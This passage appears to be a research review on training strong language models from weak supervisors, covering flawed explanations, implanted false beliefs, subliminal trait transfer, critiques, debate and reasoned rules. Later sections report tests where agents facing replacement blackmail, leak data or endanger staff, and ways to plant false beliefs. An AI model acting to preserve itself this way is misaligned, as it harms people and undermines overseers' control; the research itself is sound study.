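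Their results suggest that a capable model doesn't reliably make such corrections itself. They tested GPT-4 on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 harder ones from MATH. When simply asked to think step by step, it solved 95.5% of the GSM8K problems and 66% of the MATH problems. With plans written by GPT-4, it solved 95% and 68%. With plans by the much smaller Llama 3 8B, it solved only 83% and 55%, although it could read every step. Llama 2 7B, a less capable model, improved from 22% to 37.5% on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B's plans. The prompt told the models to use the steps in the plans, which may partly explain why GPT-4 followed the weak ones.

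Even sound reasoning can mislead a model that applies it to the wrong problem. In an example from *From Harm to Help* (2025), a worked demonstration used the digits 1 to 8 to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. It split the digits into two groups that each summed to about 18. The model then had to answer a question about divisibility by 22 that used the same digits. It reused the two groups and their sums, which the new question did not require.

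In both cases the model read the explanation in its prompt. Training gives the model even less incentive to reject a poor explanation, because the loss rewards it for predicting what the supervisor writes, whether or not it is true.

### Random slips and scrambled steps

Some errors in an explanation do little harm to the model trained on it. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions that another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had written for mathematics problems. They then damaged the solutions in various ways and repeated the training. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

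| Solutions used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct solutions with 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| Correct solutions with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Correct solutions with all digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Correct solutions with all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
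| Correct solutions with all reasoning steps swapped for steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

Random replacement leaves the correct digit as the best guess. If the researchers redraw 70% of the digits evenly from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time in a given position, and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. The correct digit stops being the most likely one only when every digit is random, which is where accuracy collapsed. As with labels, the correct answer would not remain the best guess if the supervisor made the same mistake every time.

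Training on shuffled steps harmed the student more than training on wrong numbers. After training on shuffled steps, it began more than 92% of its responses with an expression such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", copying the language of careful reasoning when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports a more surprising result from small models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some models learned only from correct paths, while others also learned to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm before giving the path. For some of the latter, the researchers swapped the searches between mazes, so that each correct path followed a search of a different maze. On mazes of the kind used in training, models trained only on paths succeeded 10.0% of the time, those trained with correct searches 79.9%, and those trained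 with swapped searches 83.3%.

The models trained on swapped searches learned to write nonsensical searches, and none of their successful paths came with a valid one. Their paths were still good, presumably because every path in the training data was correct. So a student can copy its supervisor's bad reasoning and still give good answers. But the experiment is limited as evidence about weak supervisors, because their bad reasoning often leads to wrong answers, which this training data did not contain.

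As the share of swapped searches rose, accuracy first fell and then recovered, so swapping only some of the searches was worse than swapping all of them. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. That could also explain why steps from other problems harmed the student model trained by Li, Cao and colleagues. Each swapped search was a complete search of another maze, whereas the inserted steps came from many solutions and did not follow from one another. Weak supervisors usually write a mixture of good and bad explanations, so the results for partial swapping are probably more relevant.

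### False facts

A supervisor who believes something false will repeat it, so the student sees a pattern and not random noise. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model can absorb a false claim. For each of 24 false claims, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F. Most of the claims affected the model's work on related tasks. For the cake claim, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, where the temperature matters only indirectly.

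Most of the beliefs also held up when challenged. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles lowered its belief only slightly. When another model argued against the claims over four turns, the trained model often argued back. In Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference, so a student won't necessarily discover a supervisor's mistake by thinking longer. When the false claim appeared only in the prompt, models used it in their work but often abandoned it when challenged. Explanations given as input may therefore do less lasting damage than explanations used in training.

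Training instilled false claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A student's existing knowledge therefore gives it some protection, but mostly against blatant errors, and a supervisor's honest errors are more likely to be plausible.

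Two other findings give reason to doubt that a student would discount a weak supervisor's claims. Training instilled beliefs equally well whether the documents cited real experts, invented ones or none. Larger models also absorbed the claims at least as deeply as smaller ones.

However, these beliefs typically appeared only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Ten thousand reasons of 130 tokens each come to 1.3 million tokens, so a false claim would have to appear in most of them to reach even the low end of that range. The reviewer's belief about length could recur that often, but a mistaken detail about a single question could not.

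Training on many false claims may also make a model more willing to accept new ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, stating each fact before its documents. They then put a new false fact in the prompt and asked simple questions about it. The original model treated the new fact as its own knowledge in 9% of responses, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model sometimes invented authorities to support the fact and dismissed the truth as outdated. They designed the training to have this effect, so training on ordinary explanations would probably have a weaker one.

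Marking a false claim as false doesn't reliably prevent a student from learning it. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on documents that flagged a claim as false came to believe it. According to a news report on the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents repeated the warning many times or came from a source described as unreliable. Stating the correct fact, such as who won an Olympic race, helped more but still left an average belief rate of 39.9% across six claims. Deleting a bad explanation from the training data is therefore probably better than adding a warning to it.

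The inverse-cube result shows that a model can apply a false general rule to new problems. But a law of physics differs from a supervisor's rule for judging answers, and Slocum and colleagues did not test beliefs about values. The closest evidence on rules for judging answers is the odd-one-out experiment by Lampinen and colleagues. Every feature in that experiment was equally valid, so it did not test whether a model would follow a stated rule that was wrong.

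### Habits of reasoning

A student can also inherit a way of reasoning from solutions whose final answers are all correct. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected correct solutions to the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems from two strong models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They then trained four students on each model's solutions.

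Another model then classified the individual steps. It labeled 33.3% of DeepSeek's steps as proposing a new approach, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss's. DeepSeek also moved more often from one proposal to the next without working out the first. Qwen3-8B was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another after training on DeepSeek's solutions than after training on gpt-oss's. Some of its solutions returned to approaches it had already tried and abandoned.

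All four students scored lower on average after training on DeepSeek's solutions than on gpt-oss's. Across five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.5% with DeepSeek's solutions and 54.6% with gpt-oss's, while Llama3.1-8B averaged 29.5% and 50.5%. Both sets contained the same questions and the same correct answers, so a student trained only on the answers could not have picked up either model's habits. This is the clearest evidence that explanations can pass on a weakness that labels can't, although both models that wrote the solutions were strong.

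The students fitted DeepSeek's solutions much more closely, with a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6 for gpt-oss's. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is worth learning from. The researchers found that DeepSeek's solutions contained a larger share of routine, easily predicted tokens, while the tokens that marked a turn in the reasoning were about equally hard to learn in both sets.

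To test whether the branching caused the problem, the researchers removed DeepSeek's most heavily branching solutions and retrained two of the students. Average accuracy rose by up to 3.6 points. Removing the longest fifth of the solutions instead lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points, so the improvement did not come from shorter solutions.

Reasoning habits can affect safety as well as accuracy. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that training on long mathematics solutions made models more willing to produce harmful content. The models would justify a harmful request in their reasoning, for example as being for educational purposes, and then comply. Safety fell much more when the training data included the written reasoning than when it didn't. The paper attributes this to the reasoning procedure, not the mathematics. It also suggests that less capable students may copy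 only surface features, such as wordiness, which would make a strong student more likely to inherit the underlying habits.

### Traits that no reader could find

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated text. They told a model that it loved owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. After training on these numbers, a copy of the same model chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than it had before training.

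Ordinary prose can have the same effect. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase unrelated sentences. Another copy of the model, trained on these paraphrases, preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases by a model without the instruction. The effect was almost as large, at 18.1 points, when every sentence criticised dolphins. Nearly all the paraphrases preserved the original meaning, according to checks by other models. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, dolphins and eagles.

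A filter for mistakes in the text would miss a trait passed on this way. But the effect is strongest between copies of the same model, and a weak supervisor and a strong student usually aren't copies. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) says that in the original experiments, traits passed only between models that shared a base model or were matched in behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating a trait as a direction in a model's internal states. Part of that direction is specific to the model, so text that carries the trait has less effect on a different model.

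Tang and colleagues have since shown that some transfer can occur between different models. They trained many small students on number sequences and counted the runs in which the student liked the target animal more than any student in the control group did:

| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
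| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Researchers also disagree about how far the effect depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of a conversation changed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary.

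*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that may identify and prevent this kind of transfer without harming task performance. Hidden traits are probably a minor route for a weak supervisor's errors unless the supervisor and student come from the same base model, and a human supervisor shares no parameters with the student.

### Reasons written after the verdict

So far the reviewer has been honest about her reasons, since she preferred longer answers and wrote that she did. But people and models can also reach a verdict first and then write a reason that sounds better than the real one. Sutradhar and Roger note that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

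In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that a model's explanations can be poor even when the answer is right. They gave a 20-billion-parameter language model questions with their correct answers and asked it to explain each answer. Human judges rated 99% of a sample of these explanations as grammatical but only 48% as supporting the answer. For a question about whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the model explained that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit.

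A student trained on such rationales learns to give answers that may not follow from its written reasoning. Larger students were more accurate but more prone to this inconsistency. The students in the study were smaller than the model that wrote the rationales. If the trend continues for students stronger than their supervisor, they could learn to write the supervisor's bad reasons while largely ignoring them when they answer.

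The researchers reduced the problem in two ways. They made the teacher favour words that became more likely once it knew the correct answer, which raised the share of rationales that supported the answer to as much as 63%. They also had the teacher write rationales for wrong answers and trained the student to give the wrong answer when it was shown one of them. The student's answers then followed its rationales more closely, with similar accuracy. With a weak supervisor, however, this consistency could be harmful, because a student that relies more on its rationales is also more likely to be misled by bad ones.

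Suppose the reviewer still chooses the longer answer every time but now writes that it is "more thorough". Her mistake is harder to detect, because a filter for reasons about length will find none, and in many pairs the longer answer is more thorough. A student that learns from her explanations to prefer thorough answers might even do better than if she had cited length, since thoroughness is a better rule. But she also calls padded answers "more thorough", so a student that learns to reproduce her reasons may treat padding as thoroughness and prefer the same bad answers she does.

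## Criticising the student's own answers

A supervisor may only have to notice something worth checking to criticise an answer, whereas labelling it requires her to decide whether it is right. The manager who can't tell whether a program leaks customer records can still write "make sure you know where each customer's address goes". A student that understands the code can follow this advice and find the leak, or leave the program as it is if there is none.

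### What a critique has to get right

Another reason to expect useful critiques is that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). A wrong critique may also do less damage than a wrong label, because the student can read the critique and keep its answer, whereas it is trained to match the label even if it disagrees.

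Whether critiques help overall depends partly on how good the student already is. Suppose it answers a share p of questions correctly, and that critiques lead it to fix a share f of its wrong answers and spoil a share b of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − p) × f − p × b

If criticism leads a student to fix 20% of its wrong answers and spoil 5% of its right ones, a student that starts at 50% accuracy gains 7.5 points, but one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. At 90%, the student has nine right answers for every wrong one, so to break even it would have to fix wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A stronger student may be better at ignoring bad advice, but GPT-4 did worse when it followed a smaller model's plans, which suggests that this can't be taken for granted.

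### From language feedback to AI critics

Early work used comments from people. An experiment in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) showed that only the largest models could use such comments. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, giving models a sentence with up to ten offensive words and telling them to remove up to three specific ones. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a version with 6.7 billion. This is encouraging for weak-to-strong training, because the student is the model that has to turn a comment into a better answer.

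Scheurer and colleagues then trained GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts:

1. A version of GPT-3 wrote a summary.
2. A person described its most important shortcoming.
3. The model read this comment and wrote five revisions.
4. The model chose the revision that best followed the comment.
5. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

With up to 5,000 comments, this worked at least as well as training on human-written summaries. The researchers also collected bare labels by asking people which of two summaries they preferred. They trained a second model on these preferences and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on comments. Combining the two kinds of feedback worked better than using either alone, and evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 50.8% of the time.

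Step 4 doesn't require a correct answer, but it depends on the comment being sound. If a supervisor gave bad advice, the model would still choose the revision that followed it most closely. The people in this experiment commented on short summaries of posts they could read themselves, so they were hardly weak supervisors.

Other researchers used models to write critiques for people. Saunders and colleagues showed human evaluators eight model-written critiques of each summary, and the evaluators found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. When someone had deliberately planted a flaw, evaluators found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. In 2024, OpenAI built a similar critic for code, called CriticGPT. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, reviewers preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by an unassisted person more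 than 60% of the time. People working with CriticGPT also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

### Learning to answer as if the critique were there

Jin and colleagues reversed these roles, with a weak model criticising a strong one. Each round of their training has five steps.

1. The student answers each question eight times.
2. The weak model reads the question and each answer, and writes a critique.
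3. The student reads the critique and revises its answer.
4. The researchers keep the critique if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful.
5. The student trains on the kept critiques, including those from earlier rounds.

The next round starts with fresh answers, so the critic can respond to whatever mistakes the student makes by then.

The loss is the KL divergence between the student's predictions and those of a fixed copy that is also given the critique, summed over the tokens of the first answer. Training therefore moves the student's predictions at each token, mistakes included, towards those it would have made if it had been given the critique. The revised answer is used only to decide whether to keep the critique, so it doesn't appear in the loss.

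Suppose that halfway through an answer the student has an 80% chance of finishing and a 20% chance of checking another case. After reading "you may have missed a case", the chances are 30% and 70%. The KL divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.7) ≈ 0.53

If training moves the student to 50% each, the divergence falls to about 0.09, and the student becomes more likely to check the case without prompting.

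The student can also absorb the weak model's preferences this way. If the critic always recommends a longer answer, the fixed copy will favour longer answers after reading the critique, and the student will learn to write them without seeing a critique. Checking the revised answers for correctness wouldn't prevent this, since a padded answer can still be correct.

### Results without training

Jin and colleagues first tested critiques on frozen models, whose parameters did not change. The 3.8B model Phi-4-mini critiqued the 14B Phi-4's answers on two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the GPQA science questions, the critiques raised Phi-4's score from 50.5% to 52.0%, or by about three questions. On IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, they raised it from 61.6% to 72.1%.

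The third test used 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. With critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B improved from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. The critic solved only 40% of the problems itself, so a weak model can at least criticise a much stronger one without lowering its overall score.

To test how much critique quality matters, the researchers took one critique for each question and showed it to Phi-4 alongside each of its first answers. The "best" critiques had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" had done the reverse.

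| What Phi-4 read before revising | GPQA Diamond, one attempt | GPQA Diamond, any of 16 attempts | IFEval, one attempt | IFEval, any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first answer only) | 50.5% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 77.8% |
| A critique of that answer | 52.0% | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| The "best" critique | 51.5% | 92.4% | 73.8% | 90.9% |
| A random critique | 52.0% | 87.4% | 71.3% | 88.5% |
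| The "worst" critique | 51.5% | 83.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |

The columns for 16 attempts count a question as solved if any attempt was right. This is a poor measure for multiple-choice questions, because guessing among four options would score 99%. A critique that merely made Phi-4 change its answer more often could raise this score.

The critique-guided attempts also took more computation, since the strong model wrote two answers each time. Eight of them took roughly as much as sixteen plain attempts, not counting the small critic's computation. In that comparison, the critique-guided attempts still scored higher on GPQA Diamond (86.4% against 83.8%) and IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%), but slightly lower on AIME (85.0% against 86.7%).

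On IFEval, even the "worst" critiques gave a much higher score than no critique. Some of them may have been harmless, because the researchers could pick a damaging critique only for questions where one existed. Still, much of the gain may come from the second attempt. A model that has overlooked a word limit might notice it on rereading the question, whatever the critic wrote. On GPQA Diamond, Phi-4 scored no higher with the "worst" critiques than with none. The "best" critiques did well there, but the researchers used the correct answers to select them, and a critique that had fixed one answer may simply have named the right option.

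Asking Phi-4 to revise its answer without a critique would separate these effects, but the paper's results don't include this comparison. Saunders and colleagues made it with a model that criticised its own summaries. Large models improved their summaries both with and without critiques. Revising with a critique worked better only when the model had written several critiques and picked the most helpful one. Writing several revisions without critiques and picking the best seemed to work at least as well for a similar amount of computation. The results were noisy, and a different model might notice things that the student's own critiques miss. Even so, experiments on critiques need a control in which the student makes a second attempt without one.

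### Results after training

After training, the student has to answer without any critique. Phi-4 improved on IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7%, which was both its best and its final score. This is about two-thirds of the gain that critiques had given the frozen model, although the critic had by then received some extra training.

For the science questions, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the critic was Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The student trained on 129 GPQA questions. Its accuracy on another 121 rose from 38.2% to a best of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of ten rounds. The best score is about five more correct answers than before training, and the final score is about one more. Picking the best of ten rounds by its score on these same questions also tends to overstate the gain. But the student scored above its starting point after every round, so it probably improved a little.

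A program can filter the revised answers for some instructions by counting words, but filtering answers to the science questions requires the answer key. A developer who has the key could train the student on it directly. Jin and colleagues don't report how well that would work, so there is no strong ceiling from which to calculate a performance gap recovered (PGR). They also don't include a student trained on the weak model's own labels or answers, so the experiments can't establish that critiques are a better use of a weak supervisor than labels.

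The filter is imperfect even with an answer key. A student that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, regardless of the critique. If its first answer was already correct, the student can ignore a useless critique and still pass the first check, so only the second check can reject the critique.

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) relies even more on correct answers. In its weak-to-strong experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base revised answers using critiques that contained the correct answer, and the stronger Qwen3-8B learned from the revisions. The student's average score rose by 12.3%. This shows that a weaker model can write useful revisions when it is given the correct answer, which is a different skill from supervising a problem that it can't solve.

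### Human critiques in reward models

Critiques can also help train a reward model, which then judges the student's answers. Some reward models write a critique of two responses before choosing between them. Developers usually reward such a model when its choice matches a human preference. But with only two options, a model can reason badly and still choose correctly, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning.

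Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, addressed this with 60,000 pairs of responses, all labelled with the preferred response. Only 12,000 came with a human critique. From these, a helper model learned to list the points that a good critique of any given pair should cover. A second helper then compared the reward model's critique with the list. If the critique gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its score is

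q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three points right, one missing and one misstated, q is 6/9, or about 0.67. The reward model receives 1 + λq when it chooses the preferred response and 0 when it chooses the other, where λ sets the weight of the critique score. A good critique therefore adds reward only when the choice is right. The first helper can write a list for any pair, so this part of the training also uses the 48,000 pairs without human critiques.

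The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of reward models.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the 12,000 human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Rewards for correct choices on all 60,000 pairs | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rewards for correct choices and for agreeing with human reasons, on the 12,000 pairs only | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

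12,000 pairs with critiques did about as well as 60,000 pairs with labels alone, so critiques seem to make each pair several times as useful. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the table doesn't show how well 12,000 pairs would have done with labels alone. Imitating the critiques was much less effective, and it made Qwen3-4B worse than before training. As with worked solutions, a model can gain more from an explanation when it doesn't have to copy it.

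Most of EnGRICH's advantage came from applying what the human critiques taught to other pairs. When the researchers scored Gemma's critiques only on the 12,000 pairs, the average fell to 67.4%, the same as with labels alone. The benefit also carried over to models trained with these reward models. One such student scored 84.8% on IFEval before this training, 83.7% after training with a reward model that had learned from labels alone, and 87.1% after training with EnGRICH.

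However, the supervision was strong in two respects. The preference labels served as ground truth, and a much larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the human critiques into the lists the helper learned from. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Qwen3.7-Max rather than the people. If the supervisor were weak, the lists would also include her mistakes, and the reward model would get a higher reward for repeating them whenever its choice matched the label.

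### Strong models argue, a weak supervisor judges

In debate, a safety proposal from 2018, the strong models provide the explanations. They argue about an answer, and the weak supervisor decides which of them is right. The hope is that a supervisor who can't find a flaw herself can still recognise one when a debater points it out.

Debate works best when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. MATS, a research training programme, lists a study in which two models argued for different answers in front of a non-expert judge. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also found that debate helped when the judge had less information than the debaters, but its results were mixed when the judge could see everything they saw.

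Labels from a debate can then train a student. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an early version, in which two models argued over science questions and a weak model used their final arguments to label the answers. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) developed the idea further in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where two copies of Qwen-14B argued for opposite verdicts over three turns. The supervisor, Qwen-7B, learned from correct labels to judge answers using the transcript, then labelled new questions for a Qwen-14B student. In the full method, four supervisors each read a different debate, and the student trained on the average of their predictions.

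| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor without debate | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Student, labels without debate | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Student, labels from one supervisor with debate | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Student, labels from four supervisors with debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

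On SciQ, a set of science questions, the PGR rose from 44.1% to 76.5%, but the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only 3.4 points, so the student's accuracy rose by just 1.1 points. On AnthropicHH, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, the PGR doubled from 35% to 70%, although no model there did noticeably better than chance.

A single supervisor with a debate improved the student by at most 0.2 points, so most of the gain appeared only with four supervisors. The researchers didn't report results for four supervisors without debates, which might have achieved some of the same gain. But when four supervisors shared one debate, the student scored only 91.8% on SciQ, so the variety of arguments seems to have helped.

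The student in this method never sees the arguments, so it can't copy a bad explanation, but it can learn a verdict that a bad explanation produced. How often that happens depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the judge without training a student. One strong model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The paper compared this setup with one in which the judge heard only the proposer's defence of its own solution.

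The critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs of models tested, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked the solution itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. In one of those two, the judge without a critic did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts examined. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and began to summarise the critic's opinion instead of working through the problem.

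Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Further rounds may help during training, at least with a very weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers stopped a judge from reasoning step by step and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. The model they trained with this judge became more accurate when an opponent answered its first turn, and more accurate still when it could reply to the opponent. With a normal judge, letting the model reply made no difference in preliminary tests.

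A judge who relies on a critic also takes on the critic's mistakes. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it classified correctly, for the critic-judge pair that had gained most from debate on coding problems. Recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The critic's influence may not explain the whole drop, because critics make more mistakes on hard problems, where the judge would struggle anyway. The critic and judge in every pair also came from the same model family, so they may have tended to make the same mistakes.

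## Explaining the reasons behind rules of conduct

A supervisor has to understand something about an answer to criticise it well, but she can state a principle with less understanding. The manager can't find a leak in a program, but she can write that programs must not send customer records anywhere the customer hasn't agreed to. She can also explain that customers gave their details for one purpose and could be harmed if strangers got them. A student that understands code could then apply the principle to programs she can't judge.

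AI developers already write long documents of this kind for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Opinions differ on how much to rely on rules. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's constitution treats clear rules as predictable and easy to check, but notes that they can fail in situations nobody foresaw, where judgement can adapt. Explaining the reasons behind rules is meant to help a model develop that judgement.

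### The same demonstrations with different reasons

Li and colleagues' cheese experiment used two sets of documents, each based on a different specification. One specification explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other by a liking for American culture. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set, then trained both copies on the same chats.

The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion. The copy trained on the American documents agreed more often with pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so the chats strengthened values that did not appear in them.

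Each set of documents had its intended effect, as did each kind of explanation in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues. So if a supervisor demonstrates good conduct but misunderstands why it is good, she should expect the student to learn her misunderstanding.

### From single questions to an agent facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tested whether documents could prevent agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful action to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email and finds evidence that it may be replaced. It has a chance to prevent this, for instance by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The training demonstrations were much simpler, each consisting of one user message and one reply.

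The specification for this experiment gave reasons for accepting replacement. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on demonstrations that included written reasoning. This baseline follows the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, a 2024 method that teaches a model to reason about its rules before it answers.

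| Training | Misalignment, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the training below | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Both kinds of training gave the student reasons, so the comparison is mainly about where the reasons appeared. Putting them in documents beforehand worked better than putting them only in the demonstrations, even when the demonstrations that followed the documents had no written reasoning. Neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to the result of combining them.

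The advantage depended on how many demonstrations the student received. The researchers varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning, or 10 times fewer with it. These figures don't account for the work of producing the documents.

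With the most data, demonstrations with written reasoning brought Qwen3-32B's misalignment close to zero without the documents, so adding the documents could barely lower it further on this test. A developer with tens of thousands of good demonstrations may therefore gain little from explaining the principles behind them. This is less reassuring for a weak supervisor, because 80,000 demonstrations from her would include thousands of examples of whatever she consistently gets wrong.

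### Reasons or more rules

A specification that gives reasons is longer than one that doesn't, so any benefit might come from the extra detail rather than the reasons. Li and colleagues tested this with three specifications that shared five core rules. The first stated only the rules. The second also explained the values behind each rule. The third had no explanations but divided each rule into many subrules, and was as long as the second. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

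Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment. Explanations did more to prevent policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5, the misuse rate was 20% with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, it was 6%, 2% and 0%.

One plausible reason is that a list of subrules has gaps. If the manager forbids emailing customer records or uploading them to public websites, a student could decide that copying them to an advertiser's server is allowed. The manager's explanation that customers agreed to only one use of their details also rules out copying them to the advertiser, even though she never thought of that case.

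A later experiment found almost no benefit from giving reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used three versions of a constitution to teach five rules to gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. The first version gave no reason for the rules. In the second, the only reason to follow them was that the model's constitution assigned them. The third derived four of the rules from the other one, which was to be pro-American. The three resulting models differed little on tests of misalignment, honesty and general ability.

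The reasons in that last version were rather odd. The model was told to avoid serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That is a motive for avoiding harm, but it doesn't explain what makes something harmful, so it helps little with cases the rule doesn't cover. Many harmful acts also wouldn't affect trust in American AI. Li and colleagues' explanations gave the purpose of each rule, which may be why they worked better. But Khursheed and colleagues trained each version only once, on one small model, and the two studies used different tests, so the results may differ for other reasons.

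### Teaching Claude to give advice

The strongest results for giving reasons come from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing others for crimes in fictional tests. The model took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first trained on scenarios much like the tests. Claude generated situations in which an AI agent could reach its goal by unethical means, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent did not use them. Training on these transcripts lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%.

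The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt, generated new responses to these scenarios, and removed the instruction before training. The best instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. Training on the resulting transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

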